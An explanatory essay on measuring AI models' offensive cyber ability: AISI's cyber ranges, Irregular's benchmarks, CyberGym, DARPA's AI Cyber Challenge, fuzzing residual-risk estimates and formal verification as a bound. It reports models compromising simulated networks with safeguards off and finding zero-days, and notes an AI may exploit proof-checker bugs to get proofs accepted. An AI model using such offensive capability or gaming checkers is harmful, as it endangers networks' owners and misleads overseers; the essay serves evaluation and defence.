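AISI built its 32-step cyber range, The Last Ones, as a small, weakly defended company network and deliberately left a route through it. This gave some assurance that the task was possible even while every model was failing it.

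Evaluators could also measure how far each model got before failing. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None finished, but the newer ones got much further. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best single run at any budget reached step 22. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI found no point at which the gains stopped. A model's failure to complete the range within its budget therefore did not show that it would fail with a larger one.

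In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, matching the previous record. AISI concluded that the model could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since nearly completed the full simulation, while the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5. The range is therefore close to saturated for the strongest models but still useful for testing weaker ones. Repeated attempts are affordable, since a full 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

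A failure on The Last Ones is good evidence about harder targets, because the range is easier to attack than a well-run network. It has no security staff trying to remove the intruder, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that fails under those conditions would probably do worse against a company that was monitoring its network.

When a model must work through a range in order, failing an early step leaves the later steps untested. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model could not attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts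 and The Last Ones in six of ten.

Irregular's multi-stage tests had a similar history. When Irregular introduced its Scenario Evaluation Suite, no model the company had tested could solve any part of it. The company has since found that GPT-6 Astra succeeds at least once on nine of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of long operations, and has an average success rate of 59%.

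### Zero Energy

After April, AISI set out to build ranges that the best models would fail. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. This made it more realistic than The Last Ones, but left no guarantee that an intruder could get through at all.

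AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. It had tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and without internet access.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solves | No solves |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares making a test with passing it, so it doesn't measure the model against human attackers.

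If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have seen repeated failures on a network with no planted route, and there would have been at least two good explanations. Sol might have lacked the skill, or the network might have had no way through. AISI would have had little basis for choosing between them, and a developer who cited the failures as evidence of inability would have been relying on a test that perhaps nobody could pass. The Astra models ruled out the second explanation by solving the range in every completed run, which made Sol's failures evidence of a real gap between Sol and its successors.

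Even then, Sol's failures on Zero Energy support only a limited claim, because Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, as AISI notes. The failures also don't show that Sol is safe, since it nearly completes The Last Ones and many real networks are poorly defended. On these two tests, Sol's ability lies somewhere between what The Last Ones requires and what Zero Energy requires. That gap could be wide, because AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but cannot say by how much.

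A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. The Astra runs therefore show that the models could take over the network from a foothold, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. Sol's failures are slightly stronger evidence that it lacks the capability, because it failed even with the extra access.

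The mistake also limits what the positive control covers, because no model has yet solved the range from outside the network. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test the outside start and a start with a foothold separately. If the next model fails from outside, AISI will again have to ask whether the task is possible.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching the network and responding, so the results do not show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or caused real damage on a live system. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives attackers fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The models' successes are therefore limited evidence of what they could do against real companies.

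AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and believes the models' abilities probably extend further. When a model solves a range every time, evaluators have no failures to show where its abilities end. AISI does say the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, particularly under the condition about novel attacks on hardened targets. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

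Two models solved the range the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. Evaluators who want to support claims that the strongest models lack a dangerous capability may find that even a hard new range produces no informative failures.

### Current real software

FrontierCyber uses real systems instead of simulated ones. Irregular sets up phones, routers, databases and online services, most with their normal defences, and gives the model a fixed starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file. A hidden value shows whether the model reached the goal. For many challenges, Irregular uses the latest version of the software, plants no flaws and does not know of a solution in advance. Others use older versions with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they test whether the model can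 exploit flaws rather than discover them.

When evaluators plant a flaw or use a documented one, they know roughly how hard the task is, so they can use successes and failures to bound a model's ability from below and above. Irregular says it deliberately gave up this advantage in FrontierCyber. It has to predict difficulty from factors such as the system's complexity, how closely experts have already examined it, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It uses these predictions to sort the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

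GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular reports that Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. If the difficulty predictions were accurate, success rates should fall from each band to the next, but Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, and Sol's rate rose slightly from band to band. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong, and recommends reading results across the whole suite and adjusting the difficulty scores afterwards. Until Irregular adjusts the scores, a ceiling stated in terms of these bands is unreliable, because some Hard challenges may have been easier than some Medium ones.

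The Elite band, where both models scored zero, also has no positive control. An Elite challenge may be beyond present models, or that particular phone may have no flaw that leads to the goal. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That accurately describes what happened, but someone would have to solve an Elite challenge before the result could support a claim about what Astra is unable to do.

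A model can also fail a FrontierCyber challenge but still do something dangerous, such as finding a zero-day, so Irregular looks for partial progress. On some phones, it installs an app with a distinctive name that there is no legitimate way to find through the web browser. If a model working through the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past a protection. Astra scored zero in the Elite band, but it found zero-days in a widely used database system, an up-to-date mobile device and a common browser's JavaScript engine, although for the browser Irregular had switched off one of the protections that users normally have.

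Because the software is real, it also changes. A maintainer may repair the flaw that made a challenge possible, or someone may publish the flaw and make the challenge much easier. Irregular therefore compares models only when they are run at the same time on the same dated snapshot of the suite. It says that a run in June is not comparable with one in September. Positive controls go out of date for the same reason. If a model solves a challenge in June and the vendor then repairs the flaw, a second model that fails on the updated system in September may have had nothing to find. Evaluators would need separate evidence about the software to know whether there was still a flaw to exploit.

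## What fuzzing can and cannot show

Evaluators can search a program with a fuzzer to get some evidence about whether it still has a flaw to find. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers continuously on open-source projects since 2016 and has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 of them. Researchers have turned its records into tests for AI models.

### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they track which parts of the program each input causes to run. Take a program that opens image files. Someone first writes a harness, a short piece of code that passes inputs to the part of the program under test, and usually collects a few ordinary images to start from. The fuzzer then repeats a loop:

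1. It picks a stored input and changes it at random, for example by altering a few bytes or deleting some.
2. It runs the program on the result.
3. If the program ran code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to its store. Otherwise it discards the input.
4. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input and records where the crash happened.

Step 3 lets the fuzzer make progress. A random string of bytes almost never resembles an image, so the program rejects it at once. But a small change to a valid image may get past one more check, and the fuzzer can then change that input to get past the next. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) describes AFL and LibFuzzer as the two most popular fuzzers that work this way.

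Many memory errors do not crash a program, so testers build it with extra checks called sanitizers. These stop the program and report an error as soon as one occurs, for example when the program writes outside the memory it has reserved.

If the saved input makes the program crash again, the program has a flaw, though not necessarily one that an attacker can exploit.

A fuzzing run without crashes does not by itself prove that a program has no flaws. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs". The fuzzer may not have tried an input that triggers the flaw, or the harness may have left out the part of the program that contains it. The flaw may also cause no crash, like the missing check on the library's website.

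### CyberGym: past finds as test questions

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 projects. In the main version, the agent gets a project's source code from before the repair, typically several hundred thousand lines, and a short description of the flaw. It must produce an input that triggers the flaw but doesn't have to build an exploit.

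A computer can grade the agent's input by running it on the versions of the program from just before and just after the repair. If only the earlier version crashes, the agent has triggered the right flaw.

OSS-Fuzz had already recorded an input that triggers each flaw, and the researchers reran them all as a check. Every task is therefore possible, which evaluators cannot say of Irregular's Elite challenges. But the recorded inputs are a fairly weak positive control, because Wang, Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to find a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects, far longer than an agent gets.

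The benchmark has three other versions, which give the agent more or less help. In the hardest, the agent gets only the code. In the easiest, it also gets a record of where the program crashed and the maintainers' repair. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks when given a description and 3.5% when given only the code. As with ExploitBench, failing even when shown the repair is better evidence of inability than failing with less help.

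In the first tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full benchmark, at 17.9%. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. The claimed scores above 90%, reported by depthfirst, are for triggering a flaw that somebody has already described, which is much easier than finding one.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model "mostly saturates" their benchmarks. They turned to unknown flaws in current software, largely to avoid contamination. Wang, Shi and colleagues had checked for contamination in 2025 by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. They found no significant difference in the four models they tested, although they tested each on at most 142 of the newer flaws.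 The newest flaw in the benchmark dates from April 2025, so nobody can repeat the comparison on a model whose training data runs past that date.

A low CyberGym score supports only a narrow claim about what a model cannot do. The benchmark tests models on flaws that a fuzzer found and a sanitizer can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. A model could do badly on these and still be good at spotting missing permission checks.

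Like ExploitGym's, the marking can also count a dangerous result as a failure. In the 2025 tests, agents produced 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired program, so these inputs had triggered something other than the flaw being tested. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version. The researchers traced them to nine unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average, but finding them did not raise the agents' scores.

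Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) have since built a successor, *CyberGym-E2E*, with 920 flaws from 139 projects. It tests whether agents can discover a flaw, produce an input that triggers it, and repair it.

### What a fuzzer would have found anyway

Evaluators who measure how well a model finds software flaws need to know how an ordinary fuzzer does on the same software. If a model finds 30 of the 60 flaws they planted, but a fuzzer finds the same 30, the model has added little to what attackers could already do.

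The AI Cyber Challenge is a large example. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs containing 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

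Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code of all seven systems and the records of the final. Every team ran many fuzzers in parallel and used language models to help them. Six teams had a model write short scripts that generated starting inputs for the fuzzers, and some also used these scripts when a fuzzer could not get past a check. Five teams had a model study the code and build inputs aimed at particular flaws. They passed these inputs to the fuzzers, even those that had failed to trigger a flaw, because a near miss may need only a few random changes. In three systems, the fuzzers also told the model which code they had reached, so that it could choose what to try next.

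According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 known flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, though Zhang and colleagues count 25 from the competition's database. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA's average of about $152 per task is the cost per successful submission, which could be a triggering input, a repair or an assessment of a bug report. The total comes to about $6,600 per known flaw found, but it also paid for the repairs and for finding the real flaws.

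Zhang and colleagues then tested fuzzing alone on the same programs. They ran ordinary parallel fuzzing three times, giving each harness 16 processor cores and up to six hours per run. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

The teams' systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing had missed. That number is a better measure of the models' contribution than the total of 54, but it's still imperfect because some teams had also improved their fuzzers. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that gave the system a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. Other flaws required inputs in a strict format, or correctly compressed or encoded data. Random changes rarely produce such inputs, but a model can work out the format by reading the code.

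The final also showed that a capable system can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. One program took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, which is probably part of why two leading teams' systems stopped scoring. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that checked their answer only once discarded a correct one. Zhang and colleagues could not tell from a low score whether a system lacked the ability, had broken down or had followed a poor strategy, but they thought a high score was at least somewhat informative.

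### Estimating what is left

Suppose an ecologist nets butterflies for a month. She can't count the species she has missed, but if many species have turned up exactly once, there are probably others she hasn't caught. If she has caught every species dozens of times, the next butterfly is unlikely to be a new species.

Marcel Böhme applied this reasoning to software in *STADS* (2018). Each test input is a catch, and a species is any behaviour that the tester chooses to record, such as running a particular piece of code. Let *n* be the number of inputs so far and *f₁* the number of behaviours seen exactly once. The chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is then about

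*f₁ / n*

This is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German Enigma codes in the Second World War. It is easiest to understand when each input shows just one behaviour. If a randomly chosen one of the *n* inputs had come last, it would have shown something new only if no other input showed the same behaviour, which is true of exactly *f₁* of the inputs.

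If a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and seen 20 behaviours exactly once each, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 20 / 10,000,000, or 2 in a million.

Although most new behaviours are harmless, triggering an undiscovered flaw would itself be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input exposes a flaw can't be greater than the chance that it shows a new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) concludes that when a campaign has exposed no flaws, the estimator gives an upper bound on what testers call the residual risk, the chance that the next input will expose one.

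The bound applies to a single input, but fuzzers run many. If the rate stayed at 2 in a million, another 10 million inputs would reveal about 20 new behaviours, any of which could be a flaw. The number would be lower in a purely random search, because the rate falls as fewer behaviours are left to discover.

One input usually shows many behaviours at once, so *f₁/n* estimates the average number of new behaviours per input, which can be much larger than the chance of seeing any new behaviour. Lee and Böhme give an invented example in which the estimate is 0.04 after 99 inputs. The hundredth input reaches about a thousand new pieces of code, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They propose instead counting the inputs that showed at least one behaviour seen only once. Three of the 100 inputs in the example did, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this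 method's median error was a fifth of the older method's.

### Why the estimate can be too low

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every input comes from the same random process. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption, because each input it stores changes which inputs it generates next. If a flaw lies behind three checks, the fuzzer has almost no chance of triggering it until it has stored an input that passes the first two. After that, the chance is much higher.

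In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer is coverage-guided. After the estimate reaches an acceptable level, the fuzzer might have to run for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk is that low. In the earlier example, the true chance of seeing something new could be well above 2 in a million.

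Adaptive bias makes the estimate too low, while counting many behaviours from one input makes it too high. Testers who don't correct for both may not know whether their estimate is too low or too high. Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that account for adaptive bias, and Lee and Böhme report that their method is more accurate than the Good-Turing estimator on coverage-guided fuzzing.

### The cost of the next discovery

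Using more machines reduces the remaining risk less than one might expect. Böhme and Falk ran two fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They then calculated what would have happened if the fuzzers had produced inputs faster, as they would with more machines.

More machines made it much quicker to find the same flaws again. With 512 machines, the fuzzer could find in under a minute what took one machine nearly six hours. But finding each additional flaw within the same time limit required multiplying the number of machines, so one more flaw might take twice as many machines and the next twice as many again. Böhme and Falk assumed that the machines could share their progress perfectly, so the number needed in practice would be higher.

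"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" gives an imaginary case in which Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines. Google then runs a hundred times as many, 2.5 million, for a month, and finds and fixes five critical flaws. By the paper's rule, an attacker who used the same fuzzer on a hundred times as many machines again, 250 million, would find at most five more in a month. Software that has been through this much fuzzing is therefore fairly safe from attackers who only have a fuzzer.

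### A model that reads the code

These results depend on how a particular fuzzer generates its inputs, so they do not limit what an AI model can find. Suppose only one in a thousand trillion of the fuzzer's inputs would trigger a certain flaw. The fuzzer will probably never find it, and the residual risk from that flaw is practically zero. But a person reading the code might notice the mistake in an afternoon and write an input that triggers it. Models can work the same way. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview reading a program's code, guessing where a flaw might be, and running the program to test the guess.

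In an early example, Google's Project Zero security team reported that Big Sleep, an AI agent it built with Google DeepMind, had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program that fuzzers had been testing for years (Google Project Zero, 2024). The team had given the agent recent code changes and asked it to look for related problems. The flaw was only loosely connected to the change the agent started from.

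Fuzzers had missed this flaw mainly because of how people had set them up. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out the part of SQLite that contained the flaw, and another harness used an older version without the flaw. The Project Zero team then ran AFL on a version that included it, but AFL found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. Adding relevant keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary didn't solve the problem. The fuzzer seemed able to find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to one that triggered it, because whether an input reached new code was a poor guide to finding this flaw.

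That is decent evidence that a model can find bugs that a fuzzer misses, but not that models were better overall. AFL is poorly suited to database queries because random changes mostly produce text that the program rejects. The team thought at the time that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

Stronger evidence came in April 2026, when Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem.

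A coverage-guided fuzzer can easily miss such a flaw. The line is harmless on ordinary videos and fails only when a single frame has far more parts than normal. Once the fuzzer has reached the line, running it again adds no new coverage, so the fuzzer gets no signal that it is moving closer to the failure. The flaw was not very serious, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. They also found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. That search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000 in total.

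Individual finds like these could be luck, and Anthropic chose striking ones to publish. Its test on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects is more systematic. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer or an agent can feed input to a program, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 caused one crash at level 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a few at levels 3 and 4. It also reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets, taking full control of what the program did next.

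Fuzzing had evidently missed serious flaws in these projects. The counts aren't enough to tell whether Mythos Preview was a cheaper way to find them than fuzzing, since that comparison would require running a fuzzer on the same entry points with the same budget.

When a model fails to find a flaw in real software, evaluators can learn most from a fuzzer if it does find one. The fuzzer then serves as a positive control, showing that there was a flaw to find. If the fuzzer is still regularly reaching new behaviours, the program is poorly explored, which makes it more plausible that the model missed something. If the fuzzer finds nothing either, the model may have missed a flaw that only a careful reader of the code would notice, or there may have been no flaw. Only a proof that the program has no flaw of a given kind could rule out the first possibility.

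In Anthropic's test, more than 6,000 of Mythos Preview's runs ended without a crash, on projects that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously. Some of those programs may have had nothing left to find. But after Opus 4.6's runs, evaluators could have thought the same about the ten programs that Mythos Preview later took over.

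## What formal proof can and cannot show

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those a fuzzer would never try. Developers have used such proofs to rule out whole classes of flaw in some operating systems, compilers and cryptographic software, and AI models now write many of the proofs.

### A proof about a small routine

Suppose the library's computer reserves 64 bytes of memory for a reader's name, in positions numbered 0 to 63. To copy the name in, a short routine sets *n* to the length of the name or 64, whichever is smaller, and starts a counter *i* at 0. While *i* < *n*, it copies one character to position *i* and adds 1 to *i*.

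The specification is that the routine never writes outside the 64 positions. To prove this, a programmer looks for a statement that stays true throughout the loop, called an invariant. One that works is

*0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 64*

The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because *i* is 0 and *n* is between 0 and 64.
2. The routine writes only when *i* < *n*. At that moment *i* is at most 63, so the character lands inside the reserved memory.
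3. After the write, *i* goes up by 1. It was less than *n* before, so it is now at most *n*, and the invariant is still true.

These steps cover names of every length. If the programmer had let the loop run while *i* ≤ *n*, step 2 would fail, because a long name would bring *i* to 64, one position too far. For real programs, people or automatic tools write much longer proofs, and a computer checks each step.

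The proof covers the code as the programmer wrote it. It assumes that the compiler correctly translates the code into machine instructions, that the hardware works as described, and that nothing else in the computer overwrites the same memory. The specification is also narrow, because a routine that copied nothing would meet it.

### A bound on the target

An attacker can affect this routine only through the name it receives, unless they can break one of the proof's assumptions. The proof covers every name, so as long as the assumptions hold, no attacker, however skilled, can make the routine write outside its memory. This is true for any current or future model and any prompt, scaffold or token budget. Evaluators can't establish a guarantee this general by testing a model, and the proof doesn't require them to run one.

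A proof that a routine cannot overflow its buffer is about the routine, so a model's failure to overflow that buffer is no evidence about what it could do to another program. Such a proof can support the claim that no model can exploit a particular kind of flaw in a particular piece of software. Developers' capability thresholds concern hardened systems in general, most of which have no such proof.

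### How verified software has held up

The operating system kernel seL4, which controls memory and keeps programs apart, is one of the most thoroughly verified programs in use. In 2009, its developers finished a proof that its C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. For some versions, further proofs show that the compiled machine code matches the C code. Other proofs show that one application can't change another's data, block its access to resources or read its information without authorisation.

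The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in its 10,000 lines of verified code. This is a self-assessment, but the project also reports small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, such as the startup code. Those defects make the report about the verified code more convincing, because they show that people were looking for defects and that the developers do make mistakes.

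seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of low-level assembly code in the ARM version and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They assume that devices with direct access to memory behave properly. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing channels, where an attacker works out a secret from how long an operation takes. An attacker could therefore steal information from a system built on seL4 without contradicting any theorem.

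A faulty compiler can turn a safe routine into an unsafe one. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. In the years up to 2011, researchers tested it and ten other compiler projects with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and reported 325 bugs. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. After CompCert's developers extended the proof, the researchers tested the newest version for six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. They found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

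Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months of reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
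| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One server assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, which networks don't guarantee. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the absence of protocol bugs in them is still impressive, since Fonseca and colleagues found many such bugs on record for mature unverified systems. The faulty connecting code and specifications were typically only a few hundred lines long, so testers and attackers both know where to look.

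Lean (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The AI then proved the new version correct. The main theorem is that compressing any data, up to a size limit, and then decompressing it gives back the original.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, set a Claude agent to attack this program with fuzzers and other testing tools. kirancodes first removed the theorems and the documentation, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on while it runs, and the error was in every version of Lean up to then. It also found a way to crash the part of the program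 that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved anything.

The theorem is also narrower than "proved correct" suggests, because it covers only files that the program compressed itself. An attacker would probably send a file made some other way.

The software that checks proofs can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The argument was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, according to the Lean developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers issued a fix within about an hour of his report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of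 Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean 4.33.1 show a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

Lean has several independently written checkers, and running a proof through more than one makes it less likely that a single bug will let an invalid proof through. This matters more now than when people wrote proofs by hand, because an AI system searching for a proof that a checker will accept may find such a bug without anyone intending it.

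### Could anyone prove it of the model?

A language model is also a program, so in principle someone could prove things about it directly. But a proof needs a specification, and no one can yet write one for "this model cannot produce an exploit."

For the copying routine, a bad outcome is a number outside the range 0 to 63, but whether a piece of text is an exploit depends on the software that receives it. A stranger's card number is an exploit on the faulty library website and harmless on a repaired one. The specification would so have to describe all the software that the model's output might reach, including flaws that nobody has discovered, and anyone who knew about those flaws could fix them.

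A cruder specification, such as "the model never outputs code", would be easier to write. But a model that met it would be useless to programmers and could still explain an attack in words.

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, the kind of program that language models are. A typical one is local robustness. Take a network *f* that recognises handwritten digits and an image *x* that it reads as a 7. The theorem is that for every image *x′* that differs from *x* by no more than a small amount *ε*,

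*f(x′) = f(x)*

so no tiny change to the picture can turn the 7 into a 1. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit of such proofs at networks of about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. Today's leading language models are far larger. Size isn't the only obstacle, though. Local robustness concerns inputs close to one known example, and two prompts with hardly a word in common can ask for the same exploit. A proof about the neighbourhood of one prompt would leave nearly all the others open.

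### The case for proof-based safety

The best-known proposals for proof-based AI safety mostly avoid this problem by requiring proofs about what an AI produces or does. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They proposed hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys set rules. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme that requires a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification.

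Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could accept work from a system they don't trust, as long as a simple checker approved it. In a safety case, though, this would be an argument that safeguards contain the model. The model might still be able to write an exploit, and the scheme would depend on every relevant machine blocking it.

Critics reply that a proof covers a mathematical description, which may not match the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proofs about biological harm would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Software is an easier case because it consists of exact instructions, but proving that a program is harmless to other computers still requires a description of those computers. For example, a program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown flaw in an old database server.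 The proof could not rule that out unless it covered the server's own code.

In practice, a customer who uses a model over the internet also cannot tell whether the company is running the system that the proof describes.

Another objection comes from computability theory, the study of what computers can decide. No single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A paper by Alfonseca and colleagues uses related reasoning to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently complex AI. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* objects to popular accounts of the paper, pointing out that if they were right, they would cast doubt on formal verification as a whole. The impossibility result applies to a method that must handle every program, and doesn't stop engineers from designing a particular program so that they can prove things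 about it, as Omohundro also argues.

Omohundro has since described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure against AI attacks by proving that specified kinds of adversary cannot break it. Such proofs would be about the systems being attacked, and kernels like seL4 suggest that they are achievable for some systems.

ARIA, a British government research agency, has also moved towards verifying software. Dalrymple was the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its mathematical tools instead, because general AI models had improved so quickly. ARIA still believed in the original vision as strongly as before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now applies those tools to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*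 describes the goal as letting "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified work much faster and on a much larger scale.

The two sides therefore agree more about software than about AI safety as a whole. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace work on making AI itself safe. That seems right for cyber capabilities. Verified software leaves a capable model with fewer things to attack, but evaluators still have to find out what the model could do to everything that hasn't been verified.

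### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, few developers could afford formal verification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. He argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs that would have removed them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream.

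The 2026 evidence supports him on how much work it takes to write proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching, in 102 days, including the time they spent building their method from scratch. The kernel is 6,657 lines of code. The full development is about 1.6 million lines, of which AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million and other tools generated the rest. The two researchers still designed the overall approach and gave the agents 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in total.

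Trying to prove xv6 correct exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. Some could crash the machine. One had gone unnoticed because everybody had tested xv6 on a simulator whose default settings differed from the official hardware specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found a mistake in the mathematical model of the processor. The proof would otherwise have included that mistake among its assumptions. Their theorem describes what the system can print when a user types certain commands. It doesn't establish that one program cannot read another's data, which seL4's confidentiality proof does establish within its limits.

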